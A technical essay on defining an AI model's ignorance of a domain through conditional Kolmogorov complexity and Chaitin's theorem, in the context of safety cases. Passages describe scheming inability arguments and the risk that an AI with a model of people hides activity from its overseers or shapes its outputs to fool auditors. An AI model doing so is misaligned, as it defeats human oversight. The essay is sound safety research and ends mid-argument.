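# Algorithmic information as a measure of how much a model knows about a domain

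## Why anyone would want to show that a model is ignorant

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed it independently in the 1960s. It bears on AI safety because some safety arguments rest on an ignorance claim, the statement that a given AI system has little or no knowledge of a named domain, such as human psychology or the making of pathogens. Many harms take knowledge to carry out, so a system without that knowledge is safe in that respect whatever its goals. But "does not know" is an everyday phrase, so nobody can test the claim without first saying what quantity it refers to, and information theory is the obvious place to look for one.

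Developers already use arguments of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that one form it can take is an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, so developers need not establish what it intends. Google DeepMind made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the reasoning, which is that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (a grasp of the system's own circumstances), and that the model falls short on at least one of them. Situational awareness depends partly on what a system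 knows, so the inability claim is partly a claim that the model is ignorant.

### AI that does not model people

As applied to human psychology, the argument dates from *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to put more effort into AI designs that work without human models. A human model here is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave. Much safety research instead has the system learn what people want from their choices, statements and approval.

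The main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers want to use an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities about as broad as a person's, to design the network, but they are not certain they have made it safe. They run it in a closed test environment on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger invented cities, and read its output. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to build the network.

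According to Kumar and Garrabrant, how much engineers can learn from inspecting a system's transit network design depends heavily on whether the system contains a human model. Without one, a design that looks good to the engineers is probably good, because the system had little information about what engineers find convincing. If the system does have one, the design may look good partly because the network is good and partly because the system knows what convinces its judges. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and every good design passes inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, by luck, then a design that passes is good with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If a human model lets the system get eight bad designs in ten through the same inspection, that probability drops to 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

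Kumar and Garrabrant want an independent audit. If a student revises from past papers instead of the textbook, the exam mark increasingly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject. They concede that removing human models does not make the audit fully independent. If engineers reject flawed designs and keep adjusting the system until something passes, their adjustments select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is a weaker force, since it operates once per round of debugging, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval throughout its work.

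The other main argument is about bugs. Even a correct theory of safe AI has to be implemented, and implementations contain mistakes. Engineers should therefore want every system close to their intended design to be tolerable, including the ones they might build by accident. Reversing a plus or minus sign in an objective about human preferences could produce a system that works against those preferences in detail, which would be worse than the same mistake in an objective about puzzles. An accurate record of human values inside a system also gives outsiders something to threaten.

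The bug Kumar and Garrabrant describe most sharply is manipulation. A good psychological model makes it much easier to hide activity from overseers, find loopholes they will miss and persuade them. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that modelling people and manipulating them are very close in the space of possible designs, because a system that accurately predicts how an overseer will respond to each message needs little more to choose the message that produces a particular response. Their case rests partly on intuition, and they don't present it as decisive. They also list serious objections to avoiding human models, starting with the difficulty of getting useful work from a system that lacks them.

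They put both the audit argument and the bug argument in terms of mutual information, which is the number of bits that learning one thing saves in describing another. It is zero when the two are independent. They write that a human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, and that, given the risk of bugs, people are better off if the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences is low. They give no formula for either. The audit version cannot be quite right as it stands, since a competent designer and a competent auditor will often agree because both are right about transit, and nobody should want less of that agreement. The worry is the information that the outputs carry about the auditors beyond the quality of the design. The bug version is cleaner, and it expresses ignorance as a quantity.

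But the standard definition of mutual information, which Claude Shannon gave in 1948, is hard to apply to a finished AI system. It is an average over possible cases, weighted by their probabilities, whereas such a system is a single object, so it is not obvious what the average should run over. Algorithmic information theory is the natural candidate because it defines mutual information for single objects.

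Under Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to check that it was not thinking about anything outside those problems. Such a model might be very capable and still lack much of the ability to trick people. It would also be useless for research on aligning AI with human wishes, because its safety comes from having nothing to do with those wishes. The claim that the model is ignorant is both the reason for the restricted training and what the transparency tools have to confirm.

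### The same wish in biology

With pathogens, the worry is usually that the user will misuse what the model knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the aim as a model that can help with biology research but cannot help synthesise a bioweapon, though both abilities draw on much of the same science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models "robustly ignorant" of a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge by removing related documents before training. In the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the results, co-author Stephen Casper said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

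Claims that a model is ignorant can affect how developers release it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes justified the open release of a model by pointing to the data they filtered out. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it. A developer who cannot claim that a model is ignorant has to take precautions instead. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

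### Predictions and their price in bits

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A model is therefore a probability distribution over texts. Its weights, which are adjustable numbers, determine which distribution it is. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights each.

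Developers set a model's weights mostly in pretraining. They start from random values and adjust them, batch by batch, so that the model gives higher probability to what occurs in a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller body of data chosen for a purpose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, pretrained models of protein sequences on about 315 billion tokens, leaving out the proteins of viruses. Fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins for about 1.3 billion tokens, under half a percent as many, restored nearly all the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 for the largest model. Anyone who claims that a model is ignorant therefore has to specify whether the claim covers only the current weights or also the weights that someone could cheaply produce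 from them.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome that a predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, about 10 bits for one in a thousand, and almost none for a near certainty. Taking the logarithm makes the message lengths of successive events add up when their probabilities multiply.

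A technique called arithmetic coding can produce real messages of these lengths, plus a small overhead. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the predictor. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. She keeps the share of the symbol that occurred, divides it in the same way for the second symbol, and repeats this for the rest of the message. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the symbols that occurred. Three symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval of width 1/64. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes −log₂ w binary digits plus at most two, so this message takes 6 bits plus the overhead. The receiver makes the same divisions and reads back the symbols from where the number falls. Since the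 overhead occurs only once per message, the code length of a body of data is in effect the sum of −log₂ p over all its symbols.

Suppose the domain is human choice. The domain corpus is the body of data that stands for the domain in a measurement, and the tester fixes it in advance. Here it could be 1,000 records of people choosing between two options, such as a sure $50 and a coin toss for $120. A predictor that knows nothing about people gives each option a probability of one half and needs 1,000 bits to encode the choices. A predictor that averages 0.8 bits per choice needs 800. It could reach that average by giving one option a probability of 75.7% each time and being right 757 times. Each correct prediction then takes 0.40 bits and each wrong one 2.04, for totals of 304 and 496 bits. Its knowledge of people therefore saves 200 bits on this corpus.

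A predictor can be fairly accurate and still have a long code length. If it keeps the same favourites but gives each of them 99%, it is still right 757 times, but each miss now adds 6.64 bits. The total rises to about 1,625 bits, much worse than tossing a coin. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the predictor had no knowledge of people, yet lowering its confidence would recover the whole 200 bits. A long code length alone is therefore rather weak evidence of ignorance.

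Loss is the average code length per item, which here is 0.8 bits per choice and for text is so many bits per token or per byte. Machine-learning papers mostly use natural logarithms and report loss in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 2 to the power 0.8 in this case, or 1.74; it is the number of equally likely options that would have been just as hard to predict. Maiwald and colleagues use loss as one of their gauges of what filtering took away. In their models with 650 million weights, the gap on viral proteins was 0.36 to 0.44 nats per amino acid, or 0.52 to 0.63 bits. (Those models fill in blanks with the context on both sides in view, so their loss is not strictly the length of any message, but a higher figure still means worse prediction.)

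### Facts, laws and use

A saving of 200 bits could come from memorised facts or from knowledge of general laws, such as the tendency of people to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A system that had memorised all 1,000 records could transmit them in almost no bits, but it would do no better than chance on the next 1,000. A law that saves 200 bits on these records should save about 200 on another 1,000 from similar people, so only data the system has never seen can distinguish knowledge of the law from memorisation.

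Being able to use facts or laws is different from knowing them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the stand-in knowledge, but they could use it when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the text the models were reading, as a search tool might. Conversely, a system can hold information that never shows in its answers.

Depending on the harm, an ignorance claim may have to deny that a model has specific facts, general laws, or the ability to use them. For a pathogen, specific facts matter a great deal, and a model that lacks them but could exploit them is dangerous roughly to the extent that a user can find them elsewhere. General laws are more useful for manipulation, because they apply to an auditor the system has never met. The bug argument requires the most ignorance. Kumar and Garrabrant want the system to contain little information about human preferences in any form, including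 information it doesn't use, since a mistake in the code could cause the system to use it. Code length reflects facts and laws fairly directly, but it is a poor guide to use, because a predictor can reach 0.8 bits per choice and have no way of influencing what anyone chooses.

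## Defining what a model knows by conditional Kolmogorov complexity

The predictor saved 200 bits on the 1,000 records of human choices compared with coin tossing. It would have saved less compared with a better baseline. Kolmogorov's definition removes most of this arbitrariness because it allows every method of description that a computer can carry out and takes the shortest description.

### Shortest programs

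K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, since a program can print a 1 in a loop and needs only a few bits for the number 10,000. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program that short.

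The theory uses prefix programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. A machine that reads its program bit by bit can then tell where the program ends. This makes programs longer, because they have to encode their own length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes the standard method, which adds about 21 bits to a literal copy of a 1,000-bit string. The prefix rule also lets us convert program lengths to probabilities. We can assign each program of length l the part of the interval from 0 to 1 that contains every number whose binary digits begin with that program. This part has width 2⁻ˡ. No two parts overlap, because then one program would be the beginning of another, so the widths add up to at most 1. A program of l bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ˡ, which makes K(x) directly comparable with a predictor's code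 length.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much this affects K(x). For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the two values of K(x) differ by at most C for every string x. The proof takes the shortest Java program that prints x and puts in front of it a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program that prints x, and it is longer than the Java program only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the method to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. However, C may be large, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement such as K(a) = b "is not very meaningful".

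The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as free input. Shen imagines sending x to a friend who already has a similar string. Having y can't make the task harder by more than a constant, since the program can ignore it. The number of bits that y saves is the algorithmic mutual information:

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y)

*Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) defines it in this form, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the number of bits x and y can share when a program describes them jointly.

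If the bits are shared, the amount should be the same from either side. It is, up to a small error, and this is the symmetry of information. It follows from the rule that describing the pair costs as much as describing y and then describing x with y's help:

K(x,y) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x)

The shortest description of the pair can't be much longer than the two descriptions combined, because a program can join them together. Shen shows that it can't be much shorter either by counting pairs. Suppose the pair has a description of 30 bits. Only about 2³⁰ pairs are that simple. Suppose also that about 2¹⁰ of them contain our y. Then someone who has y can identify x by its position in the list of those pairs, which takes 10 bits. At most 2²⁰ strings can each appear in that many of the 2³⁰ pairs, so 20 bits are enough to identify y. The two lengths add up to 30 bits, and they would do so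 however many of the pairs contained y.

Specifying which lists to build in this argument takes a few extra bits, roughly the logarithm of the complexities involved. Grünwald and Vitányi reduce this overhead to a constant by conditioning on the shortest program for y instead of on y. This matters little for objects the size of an AI model, since the base-2 logarithm of a hundred billion is only about 37.

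### What the weights save

Let x be the domain corpus and M the model's weights, together with the code that runs them. Then I(x:M) is the number of bits the model saves in describing the corpus. M has to include the code because otherwise every program that used the weights would also have to contain instructions for running the network, and the shortest program for a small corpus would ignore the weights.

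Take the 1,000 choices again, and treat the options that people faced as known to both sides. The predictor averages 0.8 bits per choice. A short decoding program can rebuild the choices from M and an arithmetic-coded message, so K(x|M) is at most about 800 bits. Suppose that the choices contain no further pattern and 800 is the true value. (It has to be a supposition, because no program can compute K in general.)

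The overconfident version of the predictor, which needed about 1,625 bits, gets almost the same result because the shortest program can use the weights in any way, and an instruction to read every 99% as 75.7% might take a few dozen bits. Poor calibration can therefore make a model look ignorant when measured by raw code length, but not when measured by conditional complexity.

K(x) may be less than 1,000 bits, because people's choices may follow a law that a program can state. If stating the law takes 150 bits, a program can include the law and use it to encode the choices in another 800, for a total of 950. The model then saves only 150 bits, the length of the law. If the law takes 3,000 bits, a program that includes it is longer than one that encodes the 1,000 records directly, so K(x) stays at 1,000 and the model saves the full 200. The figures below assume that no cruder law does nearly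 as well.

| Records | Saving against coin tossing | I(x:M) if the law takes 150 bits | I(x:M) if the law takes 3,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 150 | 3,000 |

The saving against coin tossing grows without limit, while I(x:M) stops growing at the size of the law. Shen proves that for any fixed M, I(x:M) is bounded however long x becomes. The bound is at most K(M), because a program for x can always include a copy of M. For a model with 6.9 billion weights of 16 bits each, K(M) is at most about 110 billion bits. A measure of knowledge should be bounded in this way, because a student who knows one rule doesn't know more when the exam is longer.

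The additive constant causes more trouble. If a translator between two programming languages takes 5,000 bits, changing the language could change K(x) and K(x|M) by up to 5,000 bits each, and their difference by up to 10,000. The difference we are trying to measure is only 150 or 3,000 bits. A developer could also choose a language that has the law of human choice among its basic instructions. In that language K(x) is already about 800 bits and the model doesn't shorten the description of x, so the developer can report that the model knows nothing about people.

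Adding more records of the same kind does not make the constant negligible. At 100,000 records K(x) is 83,000 bits, so the constant is a modest share of it, but I(x:M) is still 3,000 bits. The constant becomes negligible when a larger corpus also draws on more of what the model contains. If M saved ten million bits on a corpus of case histories, surveys and advice columns, an error of 10,000 bits would be 0.1% of the saving. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about description lengths for neural networks, that the constant becomes negligible as the data becomes more complex, which takes more than added length.

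This is a problem for claims that a model is ignorant of a domain, meaning that I(x:M) is small. Unless everyone agrees on the language beforehand, the definition can't distinguish a model that knows little about the domain from one that knows nothing, though it can distinguish either from a model that knows a great deal.

### One model and no distribution

Shannon's mutual information avoids the choice of language but requires a probability for every corpus that someone might have collected and every model that training might have produced. A developer could approximate these probabilities by repeating the training many times with new data and new random starting weights, but the result would describe the training process rather than the finished model.

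Shannon information can be far smaller than algorithmic information. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that can send only two messages carries at most one bit in Shannon's sense, however complex the messages are. If a developer has trained two models and picks one by tossing a coin, the Shannon information between the chosen model and anything else is at most one bit, even if both models contain a great deal of information about psychology. They also quote Kolmogorov, who found the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel.

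Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* They had one trained model and one dataset, which do not define a distribution, so they switched to K(x) − K(x|M) and estimated it from the probabilities the model assigns.

Replacing Shannon's mutual information with the algorithmic version loses little. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if the pairs (x, y) come from a computable distribution, the average of I(x:y) equals Shannon's mutual information to within a small multiple of the distribution's own complexity. The algorithmic version also behaves better in single cases, because I(x:M) never falls below zero by more than a constant. In Shannon's theory, an individual outcome can carry negative information about something else, because it can leave an observer more uncertain than before.

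### Laws and accidents

Most of the bits that a model saves on a corpus of text may have nothing to do with the domain. A model that knows English will compress an English book on persuasion well even if it has learned nothing about persuasion. The total saving also lumps together the effects of general laws, separate facts and memorised passages. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training sample that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and its answer. A model saves the same number of bits whether it has memorised the sample or can do the arithmetic.

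A second predictor, the reference model R, can partly separate M's knowledge of a domain from its general knowledge. The difference K(x|R) − K(x|R,M) is the number of bits that M saves in describing x when R is already available. If R predicts English well but contains no knowledge of psychology, most of the saving should come from M's knowledge of psychology. Morris and colleagues use the same subtraction with a reference model that approximates the true source of the data, so the general knowledge cancels out and leaves the memorised details.

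This difference is the conditional version of mutual information, and it also fixes the audit argument for avoiding human models. Let a describe the auditors' judgement, q the real quality of a transit design, and d the design itself. The quantity to worry about is K(a|q) − K(a|q,d), the information the design carries about the auditors' judgement beyond what its quality explains. A competent designer and a competent auditor can agree every time without increasing this quantity.

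A reference model removes only what it happens to contain. Two-part codes separate laws from accidents without one. In the version that Shaw and colleagues describe, Alice first sends Bob a model of the data and then the data in the code that the model provides. Grünwald and Vitányi use the example of astronomical observations, where the laws of gravity and a few settings go into the first part and the measurement errors into the second. For any computable probability distribution P, up to a constant,

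K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x)

Many choices of P reduce the total to K(x), including the useless one that lists x in full and leaves nothing for the second part. To consider all the choices together, Kolmogorov proposed the structure function h(α), which is the minimum length of the second part when the first part is at most α bits long.

Suppose the 1,000 choices follow the law of 150 bits. With no model, the second part takes 1,000 bits. The rule that people take the sure option 60% of the time, which takes perhaps 20 bits to state, reduces the second part to 971 bits, for a total of 991. The full law reduces it to 800, for a total of 950. Beyond that point, each extra bit of model saves only one bit of data, because the model can only improve by memorising individual answers. A model of 550 bits leaves 400 bits of data, and a model of 950 bits leaves none.

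The smallest model that reaches the minimum total is the minimal sufficient statistic, and other writers call its length the sophistication of x. Here that length is 150 bits, and the remaining 800 bits depend on who happened to answer and on what day. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain. A sender can transmit only the fact that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random, and the new picture will serve as well as the original. Similarly, a system with only the structural part of the choice data could produce convincing records of imaginary people without knowing what any real person chose.

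Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, apply the structure function to language models. They argue that as a model's capacity grows, it should first learn grammar, which occurs in every sentence, then common facts, then rarer facts, and finally noise. They tested this by training models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models reduced their loss only on the most frequent facts, while larger models also reduced it on rarer ones. Models of each size failed to learn facts below a certain frequency and made up answers instead. A small model may therefore have a good grasp of the general pattern without knowing rare details, so missing details are poor evidence that a model hasn't learned the underlying laws.

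One weakness of sophistication as a measure of a domain's laws is that it depends on the amount of data. If the law of choice takes 3,000 bits, the shortest description of 1,000 records is a list of apparent coin tosses, and their sophistication is close to zero. Including the law shortens the description only beyond 15,000 records. Another weakness is that some strings can't be usefully divided into structure and noise. Grünwald and Vitányi report a proof that the smallest sufficient model of such a string is essentially the string itself.

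### Corpus, predictor or list of facts

The value of I(x:M) depends on the choice of x, which need not be a corpus. If x is the corpus, a model that has stored all 1,000 records saves 950 bits, while a model that has only the law saves 150. The first model would then count as knowing over six times as much about people as the second. The advantage of using a corpus is that it already exists and a tester can publish it in advance.

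A second possible target is P, the best predictor of the domain. K(P) − K(P|M) measures how much of P the model M supplies, leaving out the accidental details of the sample. This suits worries about manipulation, which concern general laws of behaviour. But nobody has the best predictor of human behaviour, and it is not clear that a single one exists. Pan and colleagues expect the minimal sufficient statistic to keep growing with the data, as new facts enter the world. The measure also weights every bit equally. If P contains a parameter to twenty decimal places, a model that has it right to three places will appear to lack most of it, though the two would predict almost the same choices.

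For pathogens, a list of facts, F, is the more natural target. K(F) − K(F|M) measures how much of the list the model supplies. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which the number of bits of factual knowledge a model acquired grew in proportion to its size, so researchers can at least count facts this way. Again, the bits are not equally important. A long genetic sequence that anyone can download might take tens of thousands of bits, while the only temperature at which a procedure works might take ten. A model could lack 99.9% of the list by length and still contain the part that a user can't find elsewhere.

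The bug argument of Kumar and Garrabrant needs both the predictor and the list of facts as targets.

When the target is the predictor, a model that has merely stored the 1,000 records counts as knowing the law almost as well as the model that learned it. The law is part of the shortest description of the records, so a program given the records, unlimited time and a few bits of guidance can work out the law and apply it to the next 1,000 choices. The stored list therefore reduces the conditional complexity of new people's choices by nearly 150 bits, even though it predicts them no better than chance.

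### Information that nobody could extract

Alex Flint objected to definitions of this kind on more general grounds. In a sequence of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one part of a closed system. In the post "Knowledge is not just mutual information", he describes a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and stores the object's position. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's state carries information about where the object is. The light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where it displaces electrons and breaks chemical bonds. These traces also carry a great deal of information about the object's position, yet nobody would say that the case knows where the object is.

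Flint also gives the example of a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram. The computer is surely learning something, but its mutual information with itself was already at the maximum before it started, as a rock's is. In algorithmic terms, I(M:M) is K(M), so by this measure every model has perfect knowledge of its own weights. The measure is therefore useless for assessing what a system knows about itself, which is part of situational awareness. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information also has to be accessible and useful.

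The defect Flint describes in Shannon's mutual information also affects conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which counts the length of a program but ignores how long it runs. Suppose a model's weights contain a psychology textbook of five million bits, encrypted with a 256-bit key that has since been destroyed. A short program could try every key until one produced readable English. The search would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, but it would eventually finish, so K(x|M) is tiny and the model counts as knowing the whole book.

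If we accept such conclusions and say that the case, taken atom by atom, does contain the knowledge, then no model trained on human data would ever qualify as ignorant. Almost anything that people have made or handled bears some trace of them.

The better reply is to limit the work allowed for extracting the information. Reading the computer's stored file takes a moment, while reconstructing the object's position from displaced electrons would take measurements and calculations that nobody could carry out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) develops this idea by defining information relative to an observer with a given computing budget. Under such a limit, the encrypted textbook no longer counts as knowledge, and whether a stored list of choices counts as knowledge of people depends on how hard it is to extract the law from it.

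The limit on work has to depend on the threat. For an openly released model, it should cover at least fine-tuning that takes little compute, like the fine-tuning that restored the missing knowledge of viral proteins. For a system that might manipulate its overseers, it should cover the work the system can do by itself while it runs.

Without a limit on running time, the definition mostly overstates what a model knows, so a high I(x:M) is weak evidence that the model can use the information it contains. A low value is usually strong evidence of ignorance, because no short program could extract information that the model lacks. But the value is also low when the domain follows from a few rules. For example, a short program with unlimited time can work out perfect play in chess from the rules alone. K(x) is therefore small for a corpus of perfect games, and I(x:M) is close to zero even if M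 is a superhuman chess program.

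## Why knowledge can be demonstrated but ignorance cannot be proved

Suppose a critic claims that a model M knows something about how people choose, and its developers deny it. The critic can demonstrate this knowledge with one file. She uses M's predictions to encode 100,000 of the choice records in 80,000 bits, and adds a 500-bit decoding program. Anyone with a copy of M can run the file and check that it reproduces the records. K(x|M) is therefore at most 80,500 bits, and no later discovery can raise this bound.

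The developers have a harder job. To show that M is ignorant, they must show that K(x|M) is nearly as large as K(x), which requires proving that no program under a certain length rebuilds the records from M. Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, traces the difference to logical form. A claim that the complexity of a string is at most n is existential, so one program makes it true and a record of that program's run proves it. A claim that the complexity is greater than n is universal, because it covers every program of up to n bits, of which there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰¹ when n = 80,000.

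The critic's file shows that the records have a short description given M. Attributing this to M also requires showing that K(x) is larger, which is another lower bound. In practice, she can point out that nobody has a file of similar length that works without M. This is enough for most safety purposes, since predictions that work are dangerous wherever the information came from.

### No program computes K

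To search for K(x|M), a tester can run every program with M as input, starting with the shortest. Some programs never halt, so the tester has to run them side by side, giving each a little more time on every round. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, notes that such a search eventually confirms every true upper bound. The length of the shortest program found so far that outputs x falls until it reaches K(x|M), but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running.

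No cleverer method avoids this. The proof turns Berry's paradox into a computer program. The paradox concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe within twenty syllables", a phrase that itself describes the number in nineteen. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the formal version. Suppose a program could compute K(s) for every string s. We could build it into a search that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above one million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. If the search, including the K-computing program, takes 5,000 bits, and writing the number one million into it takes about 41 more, then a program of about 5,041 bits prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the K-computing program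 cannot exist. If it were much longer than 5,000 bits, we would only need a larger target, because the number of bits needed to write the target grows with its logarithm.

A tester might settle for a program that gives only lower bounds on K and sometimes returns zero. Shen proves that this hardly helps, because the answers of any such program never exceed some fixed number, however complex the strings. Otherwise we could use the program in the same search and get the same contradiction. Both arguments also hold for K(x|M), where every program receives M as an input that doesn't count toward its length.

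Uncomputability rules out only a general method. The developers have one model and one corpus, so they might still hope for a proof specific to that case.

### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin closed off most of that hope. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply, so a program can list all its theorems by generating every possible proof and keeping the valid ones. Let N be the length of the shortest program that does this. Chaitin's theorem is that there is a constant c, the same for all formal systems, such that no sound system contains a proof of "K(s) > L" for any particular string s once L reaches N + c. ("Sound" here means that the statements of this kind that it proves are true.)

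The proof uses another search. A program lists the theorems of the system until it finds one of the form "K(s) > L", where L is at least the program's own length, and then prints s. The program's length is N bits for the system plus a fixed number for the searching and printing. If it halted, it would have printed s from at most L bits, which contradicts the theorem it found. The theorem is true, so this cannot happen. The program therefore runs forever, which means that the system has no theorem of this form, even though "K(s) > L" is true of all but finitely many strings.

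For an ignorance claim we need the conditional form. The search program receives M as free input and looks for a theorem "K(s|M) > L" about that same M. When it finds one, it prints s, which shows that K(s|M) is no greater than the program's length, and the contradiction follows as before. Since the length of M isn't counted, the limit is about the same for a model with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion. Axioms that a program can compute from M don't raise the limit either, since the search program can compute them too.

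Two published figures together put the limit near 10,000 bits, the equivalent of about 200 words of plain text. Chaitin (1995), in *The Limits of Mathematics*, wrote out the search in a version of the programming language LISP and ran it, which gave c = 4,696 bits. Bédard suggests that N might be 5,000 bits for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics can be based. Finzi and colleagues report that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, and contrast this with the terabytes that frontier models encode. Shen estimates more roughly that it is below 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and language.

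The weights of the models in *Deep Ignorance* take up about 110 billion bits, some eleven million times the 10,000-bit limit. A serious psychology corpus might take 50 million bits to describe even with a model's help, but nobody could prove from the standard axioms that it takes more than about 10,000, or 0.02% of the true figure.

Some upper bounds on a model's knowledge can be proved. I(x:M) can't exceed K(M) by more than a constant, and compressing the weights gives an upper bound on K(M). A 5,000-bit spam filter, for example, provably contains no more than about 5,000 bits of information about psychology. For a language model, this bound is too high to be useful, and the natural way to lower it is to prove a lower bound on K(x|M).

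*On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that the limit depends on how the programming language numbers the possible programs. For any formal system, some numbering makes the limit zero, and others make it as large as one likes. The developers could get a large limit by choosing a language whose early places are filled with programs that plainly do nothing. No string would then have a short program, and this would be easy to prove. But K(x) and K(x|M) would rise by the same amount, so the developers would learn nothing about the difference between them.

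Raatikainen mainly criticizes a popular reading of the theorem, that the limit measures how powerful a formal system is. He points out that adding a long random list of equations such as 7 = 7 makes a system more complex without making it stronger. He also notes that Chaitin's N + c is only an upper bound on the true limit, which may be much lower. The true limit depends on the first program in the chosen numbering that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. These criticisms of the reading seem fair to me, but they don't help the developers.

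New axioms would raise the limit, but according to Chaitin, proving that a particular n-bit string is random takes about n bits of axioms. About n bits are also enough if the axiom states how many programs of up to n bits halt. However, nobody could calculate that number for large n, and the proofs would be enormously long. To prove a bound of 50 million bits, the developers would have to assume roughly as much information as they wanted to prove.

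For ordinary complexity, a finite list of axioms could settle which strings have K(x) above a given level, because only finitely many strings are at or below it. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) shows that this fails for conditional complexity. For some fixed constant, the true statements that the complexity of x given y exceeds that constant are together enough to prove every true universal statement of arithmetic, and no formal system proves all of those.

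### Lower bounds that hold with high probability

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) also shows that no algorithm can take a formal system and produce a string whose complexity exceeds the system's limit. Repeated coin tosses easily produce one. In Shen's example, the result of a million tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but nobody can prove it.

The reason is the counting argument used earlier for 1,000 coin tosses, which also works when M is available. Each program prints at most one string when it runs with M as input, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ n-bit strings has K(x|M) below n − k. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) states the lemma for any collection of strings and any auxiliary input, so the bound holds whatever M contains and however large it is.

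Developers can support a claim that a model is ignorant of information generated at random after training. Suppose they finish training a model and then choose a 256-bit password by tossing a coin. The chance that the password has a description shorter than 216 bits given the model is below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so they can be almost certain that the model does not know the password.

Domain corpora are not coin tosses, but the argument extends to any x drawn from a computable probability distribution P, provided that the draw is independent of M. It uses Kraft's inequality, the rule that the intervals belonging to prefix programs have a total width of at most 1. As Bédard remarks, programs that halt with a given auxiliary input also form a prefix-free set. The shortest programs for different strings given M therefore obey

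Σₓ 2^(−K(x|M)) ≤ 1

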